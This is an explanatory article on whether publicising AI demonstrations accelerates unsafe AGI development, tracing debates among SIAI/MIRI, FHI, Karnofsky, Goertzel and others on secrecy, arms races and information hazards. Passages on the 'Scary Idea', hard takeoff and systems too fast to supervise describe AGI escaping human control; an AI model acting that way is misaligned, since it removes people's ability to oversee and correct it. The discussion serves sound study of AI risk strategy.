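# Whether publicising impressive AI demonstrations speeds up unsafe development

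## The question, the groups and the idea of an information hazard

Since about 2000, people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have disagreed about how much to publicise what AI can do. Their main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. A public demonstration of an AI system, or a persuasive essay about what such systems will one day do, may bring people into safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent large harms from them. It may also bring people and money into capability research, which extends what the systems can do. They disagree about which effect is larger and whether developers would have moved just as fast without the publicity.

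An early case is from February 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which assesses charities for donors, interviewed staff of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small Californian non-profit. SIAI wanted the first AGI to be "Friendly", meaning that its goals would be good for people. Karnofsky accepted much of SIAI's worry, but he told the staff that he saw little in their record that he would call "impressive", such as patents, publications or commercially viable inventions. He wanted these as evidence that the team had rare ability, though he did not think the mission itself required them. He also thought that people with real insight into AGI ought to be able to turn some of it into harmless products along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software. The staff agreed that they had to prove themselves but were wary of patents and products,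 because knowledge generally useful for building AGI might help someone build an unfriendly one first.

They also had other ideas for impressing people. One was a panel of recognised experts who would make sense of the confused literature on subjects such as diet, which would show the group's judgement without involving AI. Two SIAI researchers were also preparing demos for a conference on AGI at Google, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, hoped to make contacts for a future Friendly AI team. When Karnofsky remarked on how few prominent people endorsed the institute, the staff mentioned, as a small sign of outside recognition, that Google's AGI team had hired a friend of their community. People who thought Google should not hurry towards AGI might have seen that hire as harmful.

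### The early groups

According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as SIAI has called itself since 2013, Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By 2003 he had concluded that giving such a system humane values was a problem in its own right, and the institute shifted most of its research to it. For some years, the institute still treated building AGI and making it safe as a single project. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it stated its purpose on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the safety problem.

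The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects. AI was one of its several interests until about 2011. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by former FHI researcher Sandberg (2024), recounts that FHI held its first conference devoted explicitly to AI in January 2011. The conference brought together people who were building AI and people who feared it. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded AI company DeepMind spoke, and the organisers passed round an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's later bestseller on the dangers of AI. FHI closed on 16 April 2024 after what it described as a long conflict with its faculty, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* (2024).

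LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, grew out of a group blog that FHI helped start in November 2006. Yudkowsky launched the forum in February 2009, and his essays on rationality, morality and AI drew many of its first readers.

In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that the risks from AI were enormous and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but that he did not consider SIAI a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky (2012) followed with a detailed critique. Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's director, read a draft and broadly agreed that its complaints were either correct or ones that SIAI had never clearly answered in writing. The critique became LessWrong's most upvoted article up to then, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile page on the Alignment Forum, which is a forum for safety researchers. Outside assessors like GiveWell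 put pressure on a cautious group to reveal its work, because the group usually has to show donors something to prove that it is competent.

### Information hazards

Much of the dispute's vocabulary comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) and dates back at least to a draft (Bostrom, 2009). Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when the information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The term caught on among people concerned with catastrophic risks, as did misconceptions about it that Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards* later tried to clear up.

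Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so a company that exaggerates what its system can do creates no information hazard, even if the exaggeration attracts as much investment as a true claim would. A hazard is also only a risk, and the benefits of sharing the information may outweigh it. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. He adds that policies of secrecy have often served special interests, and he leaves open how much information society should restrict.

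He sorts the hazards partly by the form in which information travels. His examples involve weapons, rivals and reputations, but several of the forms also apply to AI.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. In the Cambridge master's thesis *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) therefore treats the weights of dangerously capable models as hazardous information.

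An idea hazard can arise without such detail. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. In AI, one sentence is enough to tell someone that a model improves when its developer uses more computing power to train it, and a laboratory with money and engineers can work out the rest.

An attention hazard is the danger created by drawing attention to facts that are already public. Bostrom explains that an adversary must search countless ways to do harm for the promising ones, so anyone who singles out a few makes the search easier. The same reasoning applies to people who mean no harm, such as a gifted student or an investor choosing among many fields. If an essay uses textbook facts to argue that AGI will be the most consequential technology of the century, the student may choose to work on AI after reading it, even though engineers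 would learn nothing from it.

A template hazard arises when people copy a model of conduct or organisation. Suppose a small company openly hires people to work on AGI, raises a lot of money and does well. Competitors can copy the arrangement without learning any of the company's methods, and they may leave out any precautions it took.

Signalling hazards concern what an act reveals about the person who does it. Bostrom observes that some subjects attract cranks, so able academics avoid them to protect their reputations, and important research goes undone. Judging by Karnofsky's remark about laughter, AI risk had this problem in 2010. Here the hazard holds back safety research, and an impressive demonstration might reduce that hazard by making the subject respectable.

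Keeping quiet has its own risks. An adversary who notices that someone is concealing an idea may infer that it is valuable, and Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires. Silence is also hard to maintain when any one of many groups can break it, because the most optimistic group will tend to do so (the "unilateralist's curse").

### What a group can make public

"Publicity" covers at least four different acts, and the hazards differ from one to the next.

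A group can publish a method as code, weights or a training recipe. This carries data and idea hazards, but only if the audience has the skill and computing power to use the material.

A group can also show that something is possible while keeping the method secret. Bostrom classes this as an idea hazard. His example is that demonstrating a working nuclear bomb makes it more likely that someone else will try to build one and succeed. Competitors still have to do the work, but they now know it can succeed. How much this helps them depends on how much they doubted it beforehand. They learn little if most experts expected the result within a year, but a great deal if most thought it was decades away.

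A group can also claim that AI is powerful, or soon will be, without demonstrating it. This is mainly an attention hazard, and it arises from warnings as well as advertisements. Someone who hears that AGI could overpower humanity also hears that AGI would be very powerful, and an ambitious listener may remember only the power.

Last, a group can invite people to join the work. SIAI's staff listed "evangelism" among their activities in 2011, meaning getting more people interested and preparing for a Friendly AI team. An invitation directs attention, and it also provides a template when it presents a particular career as one to imitate. The group cannot control what newcomers do next. Someone who joins to make AGI safe has already learnt to take AGI seriously, and may later accept a job building it.

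A product launch can include a technical report, a live demonstration, a forecast from the chief executive and a list of job vacancies, all on the same day. If the launch attracts new investment or recruits, it is hard to tell which part attracted them.

### How publicity could speed development or help safety

Publicity can speed development by proving feasibility, attracting money and talent, and increasing rivalry. Proof of feasibility lets people already in the field drop other approaches and tell their sponsors with more confidence that the goal is within reach. Attention also brings in money, as SIAI knew from its own accounts. It spent around $500,000 a year, and of the $500,000 to $700,000 it took in over the year before the interview, $250,000 came from the investor Peter Thiel. A rich person persuaded by SIAI that AGI mattered could donate to SIAI, but could also back a company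 building AGI. Talented people can also go to such companies, as the friend whom Google hired had done.

A demonstration can spur rivals even if it teaches them nothing technical. Bostrom describes the Apollo programme as a direct response to the United States' embarrassment at the Soviet launch of Sputnik 1. The launch challenged the American claim to be ahead, though it gave engineers there no blueprint. He also describes how a leader in military technology can speed up a race without gaining anything by it. If secrecy can keep a country no more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemy, introducing new generations faster will not lengthen its lead, and both countries will reach the more destructive weapons sooner. An AI laboratory that shows off each new system to stay ahead could be in the same position. Bostrom offers the argument as a possibility, without measurements,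 and how far it applies to AI depends on how quickly methods leak between laboratories.

Publicity can also help by warning people and recruiting them into safety research. A warning gives governments, researchers and the public a reason to prepare while there is still time. MIRI writes that the success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, set off a much wider discussion of extinction risk in 2023. This causal claim is one organisation's judgement, but MIRI had been trying to draw attention to the danger for about two decades and has no motive to flatter a commercial product. Safety research recruits through the same essays, conferences and demonstrations as the talent route, but for different jobs.

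### What "accelerates" has to mean

Testing whether publicity accelerates AI requires comparing the date when a capability arrived with the date when it would have arrived without a given demonstration. The gap between these dates is the demonstration's counterfactual effect on speed. A rush of investment afterwards does not establish such a gap, because the investors might have invested anyway. Competitors' plans also limit the size of the gap. If another laboratory was going to show the same result three months later, the first demonstration probably sped up development by about three months at most.

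People who fear AGI also care how much safety research gets done before it arrives, which depends on more than the speed of AGI development. As an invented example, suppose that AGI requires 30,000 person-years of capability research, and that 1,000 people are working on it alongside 10 safety researchers. AGI then arrives after 30 years, with 300 person-years of safety research done. Now suppose that publicity at the outset adds ten people to each side. AGI arrives between three and four months sooner, but the safety work nearly doubles, to about 594 person-years. If the publicity instead adds 500 people to capability research and one to safety, AGI arrives ten years sooner and the safety work falls from the original 300 person-years to 220.

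Under these assumptions, the safety work completed before AGI equals *W* × *s*/*c*, where *W* is the capability research that AGI requires, *s* is the number of safety researchers and *c* is the number of capability researchers. For a given *W*, only the ratio of *s* to *c* matters. If the field starts with 10 safety researchers and 1,000 capability researchers, publicity increases the total as long as more than about one newcomer in a hundred goes into safety. This threshold is low, but it rises as safety research becomes a larger share of the field.

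The model is crude. It treats all researchers as equal, although one newcomer who founds a laboratory may matter more than a hundred who join one, and it leaves out money and computing power. It also assumes that extra people can always make up for lost time, but they often can't, because laws take years to pass and some research cannot start until earlier research has finished. So two people can agree on every number and still disagree about publicity, with one welcoming it because they think safety mostly needs researchers and the other objecting because they think it mostly needs time.

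The numbers are hard to get in any case. To count the Google hire as acceleration, we would need to know whether that person would have gone to work on AGI without meeting SIAI's community, and whether Google would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

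## The case for restraint: publicity draws in people who build AI

People who favour restraint think they can make their case without those numbers, because it is easier to observe that far more people work on capability research than on safety research, with far more money and computing power. Much of what a safety-minded group might learn about how intelligence works would help both kinds of research, since building a safe AGI also requires knowing how to build an AGI. If the group publishes its findings, they will mostly be used to build AI, because nearly everyone able to use them will be trying to build it.

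Publication is also hard to undo, whereas a group that keeps a result private can still publish it later if it proves harmless. That is a reason to wait when nobody can tell how dangerous a result is, and many people around SIAI thought that almost nothing would be lost by waiting. Bostrom had argued that, for a utilitarian, lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last for years or decades.

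The same reasoning applies to attention. A student who becomes excited about AGI will find that most of the open jobs are in capability research, and an investor will look for a company to fund, since a safety charity pays no return.

### What SIAI told GiveWell

SIAI's staff used a version of this argument in February 2011, when they resisted the request for patents and products. They told Karnofsky that releasing generally useful knowledge about AGI could "work directly against our mission".

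Karnofsky had asked because he knew too little about AI to judge SIAI's research directly, so he looked at how better-informed people behaved. The famous ones mostly ignored SIAI's arguments, and the ones he knew personally mostly disagreed with them. Even the impressive people who spoke at the institute's annual conference seldom endorsed SIAI explicitly. The staff pointed to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas, found none, and become a donor. Karnofsky said talking to Tallinn might move him towards changing his mind.

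The staff blamed their thin record partly on changes of direction. Yudkowsky had been creating a programming language called Flare, which might have impressed outsiders, but he dropped it when he decided it was the wrong problem. Karnofsky accepted this but said he would still wait for achievements, even if there were good reasons why none had appeared.

He thought the staff were probably wrong about secrecy. Selling speech recognition or translation software would bring SIAI profits, prestige and useful connections. It would also make the team accountable to something other than its own intuitions, which he thought was quite valuable in itself. He doubted that the risks outweighed these benefits. The staff said they broadly disagreed but were still discussing the question among themselves and could change their position.

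Some people had told Karnofsky that the stakes were so large that even an infinitesimal chance of success made SIAI's project worth funding. He rejected this argument, and SIAI's staff said they did too. His doubts were more about the team than the danger. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a later and deliberately shallow overview, called it plausible that people would develop systems this century that could do many or even all cognitive tasks.

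Karnofsky gave translation as an example of a benign area. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a paper that tested it mainly on machine translation. So a result in a harmless-looking field can matter a great deal for AGI, as SIAI's staff feared. But Google published the transformer without any help from SIAI, and the institute's silence did not delay it.

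### Differential equations before algebra

According to a LessWrong commenter, the SIAI researcher Anna Salamon once compared the institute's task to discovering differential equations before anyone unconcerned with friendliness discovered algebra. In this analogy, algebra is the knowledge needed to build any AGI, and building a safe one also requires differential equations, which are harder and depend on algebra.

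This plan would require SIAI to discover the algebra as well, and then keep it secret until the rest of the work was done. SIAI could not publish the algebra to get help, because that would give everyone else the one thing they lacked. A handful of people would have to do more work than all the other AI researchers in the world, and finish it sooner.

The commenter who reported the remark took it to mean that, in practice, someone with promising ideas about AGI should join SIAI, FHI or a similar group instead of publishing. The group would keep the newcomer on a long probation, watching for signs that they put reputation first, and would share its own insights only after they had promised to stay for life. The closest precedent he gave was the decades-long US requirement that companies get permission before exporting advanced computers and machine tools to the Soviet Union and its allies.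 SIAI did not go that far, but in 2018, after it had been renamed MIRI, it made non-disclosure the default for its new research.

Another commenter replied that aiming for an advanced goal does not let anyone skip the basics. The plan also relied on the group being on the right track and on nobody else finding it. If people discussed AGI openly on LessWrong, the forum could at least keep the discussion centred on safety.

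Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, had raised a similar objection in the comments under Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). Legg expected that making AGI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. He thought SIAI was unlikely to be first, because it was one small group among many, had chosen a harder version of the problem, and had ruled out some of the available methods. If it was not first, he thought its work was unlikely to affect the future.

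Yudkowsky answered that he had already worked out a handful of basic problems that looked fatal, and that people building AGI wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He said their excuse was always that someone else would win if they delayed. He thought researchers had to ignore rivals and time pressure to see what the problem required. This is a good reason for SIAI not to hurry, but it doesn't answer Legg's point about finishing second. A later commenter suggested that SIAI's finished safety work might be combined with someone else's AGI. That could help, but only if SIAI told the builders about the work and they were willing to use it.

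### The fear of an arms race

Governments can spend more on AI than any of the people discussed so far. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as expecting governments to have more resources than any private company once they become serious about superhuman AI. Persuading a government that AGI matters could therefore speed up development more than persuading even a large number of students.

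In a footnote to *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers recalls discussing the "intelligence explosion" with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design more capable successors, which design still more capable ones. Someone asked whether the US military or another branch of government might try to prevent this because of the risks. The consensus was that they would not, because holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power reached it first. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once people recognised the possible consequences. By the same reasoning, the US government would see its own advanced AI as risky and a Chinese one as far riskier.

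One LessWrong user who heard about the discussion concluded that such thoughts would probably result if the idea became more popular, and that politicians and soldiers might encourage developers to build self-improving AI as fast as possible so that China did not win. A conversation at one military academy is weak evidence of what a government would do, but this audience came away with a reason not to stop even after hearing about the danger from a philosopher who took it seriously.

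Carl Shulman, a researcher at SIAI, studied the problem in more detail in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). The paper took up a dispute between writers who wanted regulation to slow AI down and enthusiasts who replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation. The enthusiasts sometimes cited failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and Shulman examined where that comparison fails. He returned to the subject two years later with Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the company InhibOx.

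Shulman and Armstrong argue that a small lead could matter much more in AI than it did with nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers held their first tests in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union and Britain drew on knowledge from the American project. If an intelligence explosion greatly accelerated research, a country only months behind could be many technological generations behind. The leader might then be able to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals safely, which a single new generation of weapons would be unlikely to allow.

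AI could also cause a catastrophe during its development. Everyone would suffer from such an accident, but the winner would get the benefits of coming first, so each country would have a reason to run more risk than is good for the world. Shulman and Armstrong give the example of using more computing power, which would speed up progress but make the systems work too fast, or in too many copies, for people to supervise in detail. The countries that were most optimistic about the risk, or most cavalier about it, would be more likely to take the lead. According to MIRI, Shulman later contributed to a formal model of such a race, in which extra teams can make a disaster more likely.

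These incentives exist only if governments believe that AI could be this powerful, so the worry about an arms race is a reason to avoid publicity. Campaigners who convince a government that AI is dangerous will probably also convince it that it could gain a lot from AI. But governments would need the same belief to agree not to race. Shulman and Armstrong thought that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, though inspectors would find it harder to monitor researchers and computers than rare radioactive materials.

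Legg described the same difficulty in 2011, in LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*. Alexander Kruel, a member of the forum, had emailed questions to AI researchers and other academics to find out how aware they were of the risks. Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He said awareness of the risks was too low, but that raising it could do harm as well as good. By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might be panicking in secret, which could lead to some kind of arms race, and he thought that would probably be bad.

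Legg had just said that too few people were aware of the danger, so he was not recommending silence. He expected the study of AGI risks to remain on the fringe until more people took human-level AI seriously. His answer could even support speaking up early, while companies and governments still have time to react calmly, though it also suggests that a warning can be most dangerous once people take it seriously.

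Defence analysts have since taken up the worry. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on competition between the United States and China, some of which consider whether the race itself or the uncertain period before AGI is the greater danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) disputes the reasoning that Chalmers heard at West Point. The case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on the same assumptions, a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy. If they are right, a government that accepted the whole argument would hold back, and publicity does the most damage when officials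 remember only the part about military advantage.

### A warning heard as an invitation

The young Yudkowsky is the standard example of someone who heard about a danger and decided to build faster. He grew up on books that credited scientists and engineers with almost every improvement in human life, and he distrusted people who said that technology had risks as well as benefits. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls a debate in 1997 or 1998 about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. Some fellow enthusiasts said it would be easy to defend against. He thought this was foolish, and while arguing with them he first noticed that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at risk. He decided that "we had to run full steam ahead on AI", so that it would arrive before nanotechnology.

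At that stage Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI to be moral. In emails from December 1998, he argued that superintelligent beings would be bound by any objectively correct moral reasoning, and that there was "a REAL problem" if they were not (Yudkowsky 1998). Bostrom replied that he was not at all certain that superintelligence implied morality, since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. Less than two years later Yudkowsky co-founded SIAI to speed up AI. He recounts in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he saw what was wrong with his 1997 AI proposals only when he looked back at them in late 2002.

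Yudkowsky's story is weaker evidence against publicity than it looks. The danger that alarmed him came from nanotechnology, and he says he had been planning to build AI all along. The alarm gave him a new reason for the old plan, so it probably changed little about what he did. His story does show that a clever and sincere person can accept that a technology may cause extinction and change almost nothing about what they do. It also shows that such a person may change course a few years later. Bostrom was one of the people who argued the other side to Yudkowsky.

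Legg's career is a better example of publicity drawing someone in. He told TIME that he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a popular book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, while working as a software engineer. After reading it, he put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. He took the prediction seriously enough to go back to university, starting a PhD in 2003, and he co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to develop AGI. He also went on to lead DeepMind's technical safety team for AGI, so he isn't only a builder.

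Talking to builders privately seems to have achieved little in those years. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* mentions that Yudkowsky used to argue with people who hoped to create AGI, and "sort-of-succeeded" in convincing one of them to take friendliness into account. He doesn't give a count of the others. If builders are usually this hard to persuade, most of those a campaign reaches will keep building, and the newcomers it attracts may start building too.

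### Testing the argument

The harm a published result does depends on who can use it and how soon someone else would have found it. As a purely illustrative example, suppose AGI will arrive in 20 years and ten people will work on safety until then. Four of them belong to a group that discovers a technique that makes any AI researcher 10% more productive. Others would discover it in two years anyway.

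If the group publishes, builders work faster for two years and AGI arrives about two months sooner. The ten safety researchers together lose just under two person-years of work before it arrives. The six who did not already have the technique also work faster for two years, which adds 1.2 person-years. Publishing therefore does slightly more harm than good. The group would do better to tell the six privately, which would speed up their work without bringing AGI closer, and this is easy in a field of ten people.

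If a result speeds up safety research and AI building by the same percentage, and nobody in safety had it already, the gain and the loss roughly cancel, however many builders there are. Supporters of restraint therefore have to show that builders would benefit proportionally more from the result. They often would, because they have the engineers and computing power to apply a new technique on a large scale. If the technique speeds up safety work by only 2%, publication gains the six outsiders only about a quarter of a person-year. Similarly, recruits reduce the total of safety work only if they lean towards building even more than the existing field does.

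If others would find the technique in three months instead of two years, the loss and the gain both fall to an eighth of their original size. Credibility can then matter far more. If publishing makes the group look competent and attracts one extra safety researcher at the start, that person contributes nearly 20 person-years, about ten times what the group would lose by publishing even in the original example. This is close to Karnofsky's view of SIAI.

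If publishing a breakthrough brought AGI forward by five years, however, the ten safety researchers would lose 50 person-years, and the group would need four new recruits to make up for it. The case for restraint is therefore strongest for rare results that would otherwise stay undiscovered for years, and weak for the ordinary work that fills most patents and journals. A group may not know which kind of result it has, and the permanence of publication matters most in that case. But waiting also causes permanent losses, because a researcher who would have joined in 2011 but didn't cannot put in those years later.

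The example also leaves out how secrecy affects the quality of safety research. In July 2011, a LessWrong post called *Self-improving AGI* proposed that people concerned with AGI become more guarded as the public began to take the subject seriously. Its author feared public hostility more than recruitment by builders. He thought outreach was fine for the time being because people who rejected the ideas ignored them, and those it convinced might help.

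One reply was that secrecy would make an accident more likely. Programs almost always contain mistakes, and people are less likely to find them when few can read the code, which is why cryptographers distrust unpublished systems. A secret team that discovered a tempting but dangerous design would also be less likely to warn others with similar designs. Three secret teams might each have one part of a safe design and never put the parts together.

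Legg told Kruel in an interview that safety research had a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody yet agreed on how a human-level AI would work, and abstract analysis would be shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI. If he was right, safety researchers need much of the same knowledge that restraint would keep from builders. A large, secretive group might produce that knowledge itself, but SIAI was small.

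Outsiders also cannot tell whether a secretive group has anything to hide. One LessWrong reader guessed that SIAI had not got far enough to have secrets worth keeping, but admitted he had little evidence. Karnofsky could not tell either, even after interviewing the staff.

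## The case for publicity: warning, scrutiny and time to prepare

People who favour publicity think it exposes researchers' mistakes to criticism and gives society time to prepare. A secretive group finds it harder to correct its mistakes because people who might have joined and argued with its members never hear about the work. Governments cannot prepare for AI systems that they have never seen and do not believe in.

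The time available for preparation runs from when people start taking AGI seriously until it arrives. Suppose AGI will arrive in 20 years and governments will notice in 15, which leaves them five years to pass laws and train inspectors. If a striking demonstration today makes them notice in five years but also brings AGI forward by three, they have 12 years. Publicity gives governments more time to prepare whenever it brings the alarm forward by more than it brings AGI forward, provided that alarmed governments prepare instead of racing. A warning without a demonstration would be better still if people believed it, but few people believed such warnings in 2010.

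Criticism is more likely to catch a flaw when more people can offer it. If each outside reader of a design has a 2% chance of spotting a particular flaw, ten independent readers will all miss it about 82% of the time, while 200 will all miss it less than 2% of the time. Real readers share blind spots, so the gain is smaller in practice. They also need to see the design, and a film of a robot making coffee does not show how the robot works. The argument from criticism therefore supports publishing methods, which is also the kind of publicity that gives rival builders the most technical help.

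### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, argued for building AGI in public. In 2008 his company Novamente and SIAI, the institute that was wary of patents in 2011, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an AGI project whose code anyone can read, use and alter. Goertzel took the title of director of research at SIAI, but OpenCog was the only research he directed. SIAI's involvement shrank after its leadership changed.

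When Ben Goertzel blogged about his AGI work in 2010, readers influenced by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) wrote that they hoped his OpenCog project would fail so that it didn't kill everybody. One compared going ahead without being completely certain of safety to committing the Holocaust. In October, Goertzel replied with an essay about what he called the "Scary Idea", the belief that advanced AGI will very probably end the human race unless its builders start from a provably safe design.

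Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, but said that showing this was possible was very different from showing it was likely. He had never found a clear argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together himself. In his version, most possible minds would not care about people, and human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with a rough copy of them might soon lose all respect for them. Past some level of intelligence, an AGI would probably improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it (a "hard takeoff"), and unless it had started from a provably Friendly design, it would probably not respect people's right to exist.

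He found the claim about possible minds reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the rest. Human values had changed throughout history and seemed fairly robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely until a system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could produce the proof SIAI wanted. A proof about a real machine relies on the laws of physics, which physicists revise, and on an exact definition of friendliness, which nobody has. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. His own GOLEM design might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

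Instead, he wanted researchers to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics by experiment. Humanity could then decide, with much better knowledge, whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He also thought delay would lead to deaths, since advanced AGI could help cure diseases.

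But if the Scary Idea is correct, the experiments are themselves dangerous, because an artificial toddler might start improving itself before anyone had learnt much from it. Goertzel acknowledged that SIAI's supporters would see his plan this way.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel debated their underlying differences in January 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Muehlhauser said he believed they agreed that AGI was likely this century, that it might destroy humanity, and that a good result would take careful effort. He suspected that they disagreed about how to reason. He wanted to approximate the ideal rules of logic, probability and decision theory as closely as possible. Goertzel used probability in his own designs but thought the mathematical arguments for treating it as the one correct method did not apply to minds with limited computing power.

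They also disagreed about goals. Goertzel felt that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was a stupid goal, somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by human standards, and that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. If he is right, an AI will not necessarily become kinder as it becomes more intelligent. That makes the danger more credible, but it is also a good reason to test the goals of early systems. Whether such tests are safe depends mostly on how suddenly a system could become uncontrollable, which neither man could settle by argument.

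Some safety researchers have since moved closer to Goertzel's view of experiments. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews on the website of the research organisation FAR AI, found people most excited about governance research and two technical approaches, mechanistic interpretability (which tries to work out what happens inside a model) and black-box evaluation (which tests a model's behaviour from outside). Both technical approaches require a working system. There was no consensus on what mistakes the safety movement had made, but some interviewees thought it had relied too much on theory and been too insular. Researchers can value experiments without wanting to help build the systems they experiment on, and some interviewees said that supporting the leading AGI companies had contributed to a race.

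Goertzel, who argued for openness, thanked SIAI for bringing the risks to futurists' attention, but he said the Scary Idea would do harm if more people believed it and was glad that few did. So he wanted publicity for AGI research and for moderate accounts of the risk, but not for the claim that AGI would probably kill everyone. He has kept to this view. Shapira, who interviewed him for the programme *Doom Debates*, introduced him as strongly disagreeing with Yudkowsky's more pessimistic view.

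### Open development and an AGI "Sputnik"

In *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011), Goertzel said that he and five or ten others could in principle build an AGI while "locked in a basement". In practice, his OpenCog project was recruiting programmers worldwide and relied largely on money from commercial applications. He was also helping to organise a conference in Hong Kong that he hoped would attract business partners and funding for the project, so for him open development and publicity were largely the same activity.

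Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, set out the safety argument for developing AGI openly. Like the LessWrong critic of secrecy, they expected more readers to find more of a program's mistakes, and they added that outside theorists could find specific flaws in a public design. They also distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone. Secrecy might not keep an AGI out of the wrong hands, because a project member could defect, an outsider could seize the project by force, or its leaders could become corrupt.

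In his 2008 paper on open-source AI, Bill Hibbard also worried about corruption. He thought the law should treat the designers of powerful AI as agents of all humanity. He thought the stakes would tempt them to serve themselves, and that the public could guard against this only if it could inspect their designs.

Goertzel and Pitt admitted that terrorists might use public code to make something terrible. They observed that terrorist groups had made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in textbooks and on the internet, apparently because their members rarely had the skill to apply it. This is somewhat reassuring about terrorists, but the previous section's worry was about companies, which employ plenty of people with that skill. Goertzel and Pitt called their preference for openness an intuition and said that neither open nor closed development was a cure-all.

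Their paper also discusses an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes it obvious to the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI is possible fairly soon. According to LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment*, Goertzel coined the term in a 2011 interview and hoped such a demonstration would win funding for OpenCog. He expected an early one to bring in enough money for computer scientists to overtake researchers trying to reach AGI by simulating the brain. This argument for publicising capability relies on the same effect that supporters of restraint fear, which is that impressive demonstrations attract funding for AGI development.

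Goertzel and Pitt thought such a moment would also make a ban on AGI research almost impossible. Some countries would see the benefits and continue the research while others were still negotiating, and a hidden software project would be much harder to detect than a nuclear test. A failed ban might leave AGI to countries that cared less about ethics. They thought the exception would be if progress stalled after the demonstration, giving governments time to agree on a treaty.

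They did not expect a ban before the Sputnik moment either, because AI would already be useful in search engines, trading and military planning, and nobody could say exactly where such tools ended and AGI began. They therefore recommended developing AGI and its ethics together as soon as possible, before there was enough computing infrastructure for less scrupulous developers to rush ahead by brute force.

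If they were right about bans, an early demonstration sacrifices little, because governments were never going to stop AGI. On the same account, someone who thinks a ban is possible should instead try to get the rules agreed before anyone stages the demonstration. The ethical work also has to be well advanced by then. A sudden sensation that won money for OpenCog would have left less time for that work, unless OpenCog spent much of the money on safety.

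### Tools or awareness

Warnings can spread without any demonstration, and most of what SIAI had achieved by 2011 was to spread them this way. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, whether SIAI should do more of this work. Tallinn said that SIAI's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, since the AI developers he had spoken to were not necessarily aware of it. He quoted one developer who was aware of it, Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, even if it was annoying to admit that he was right.

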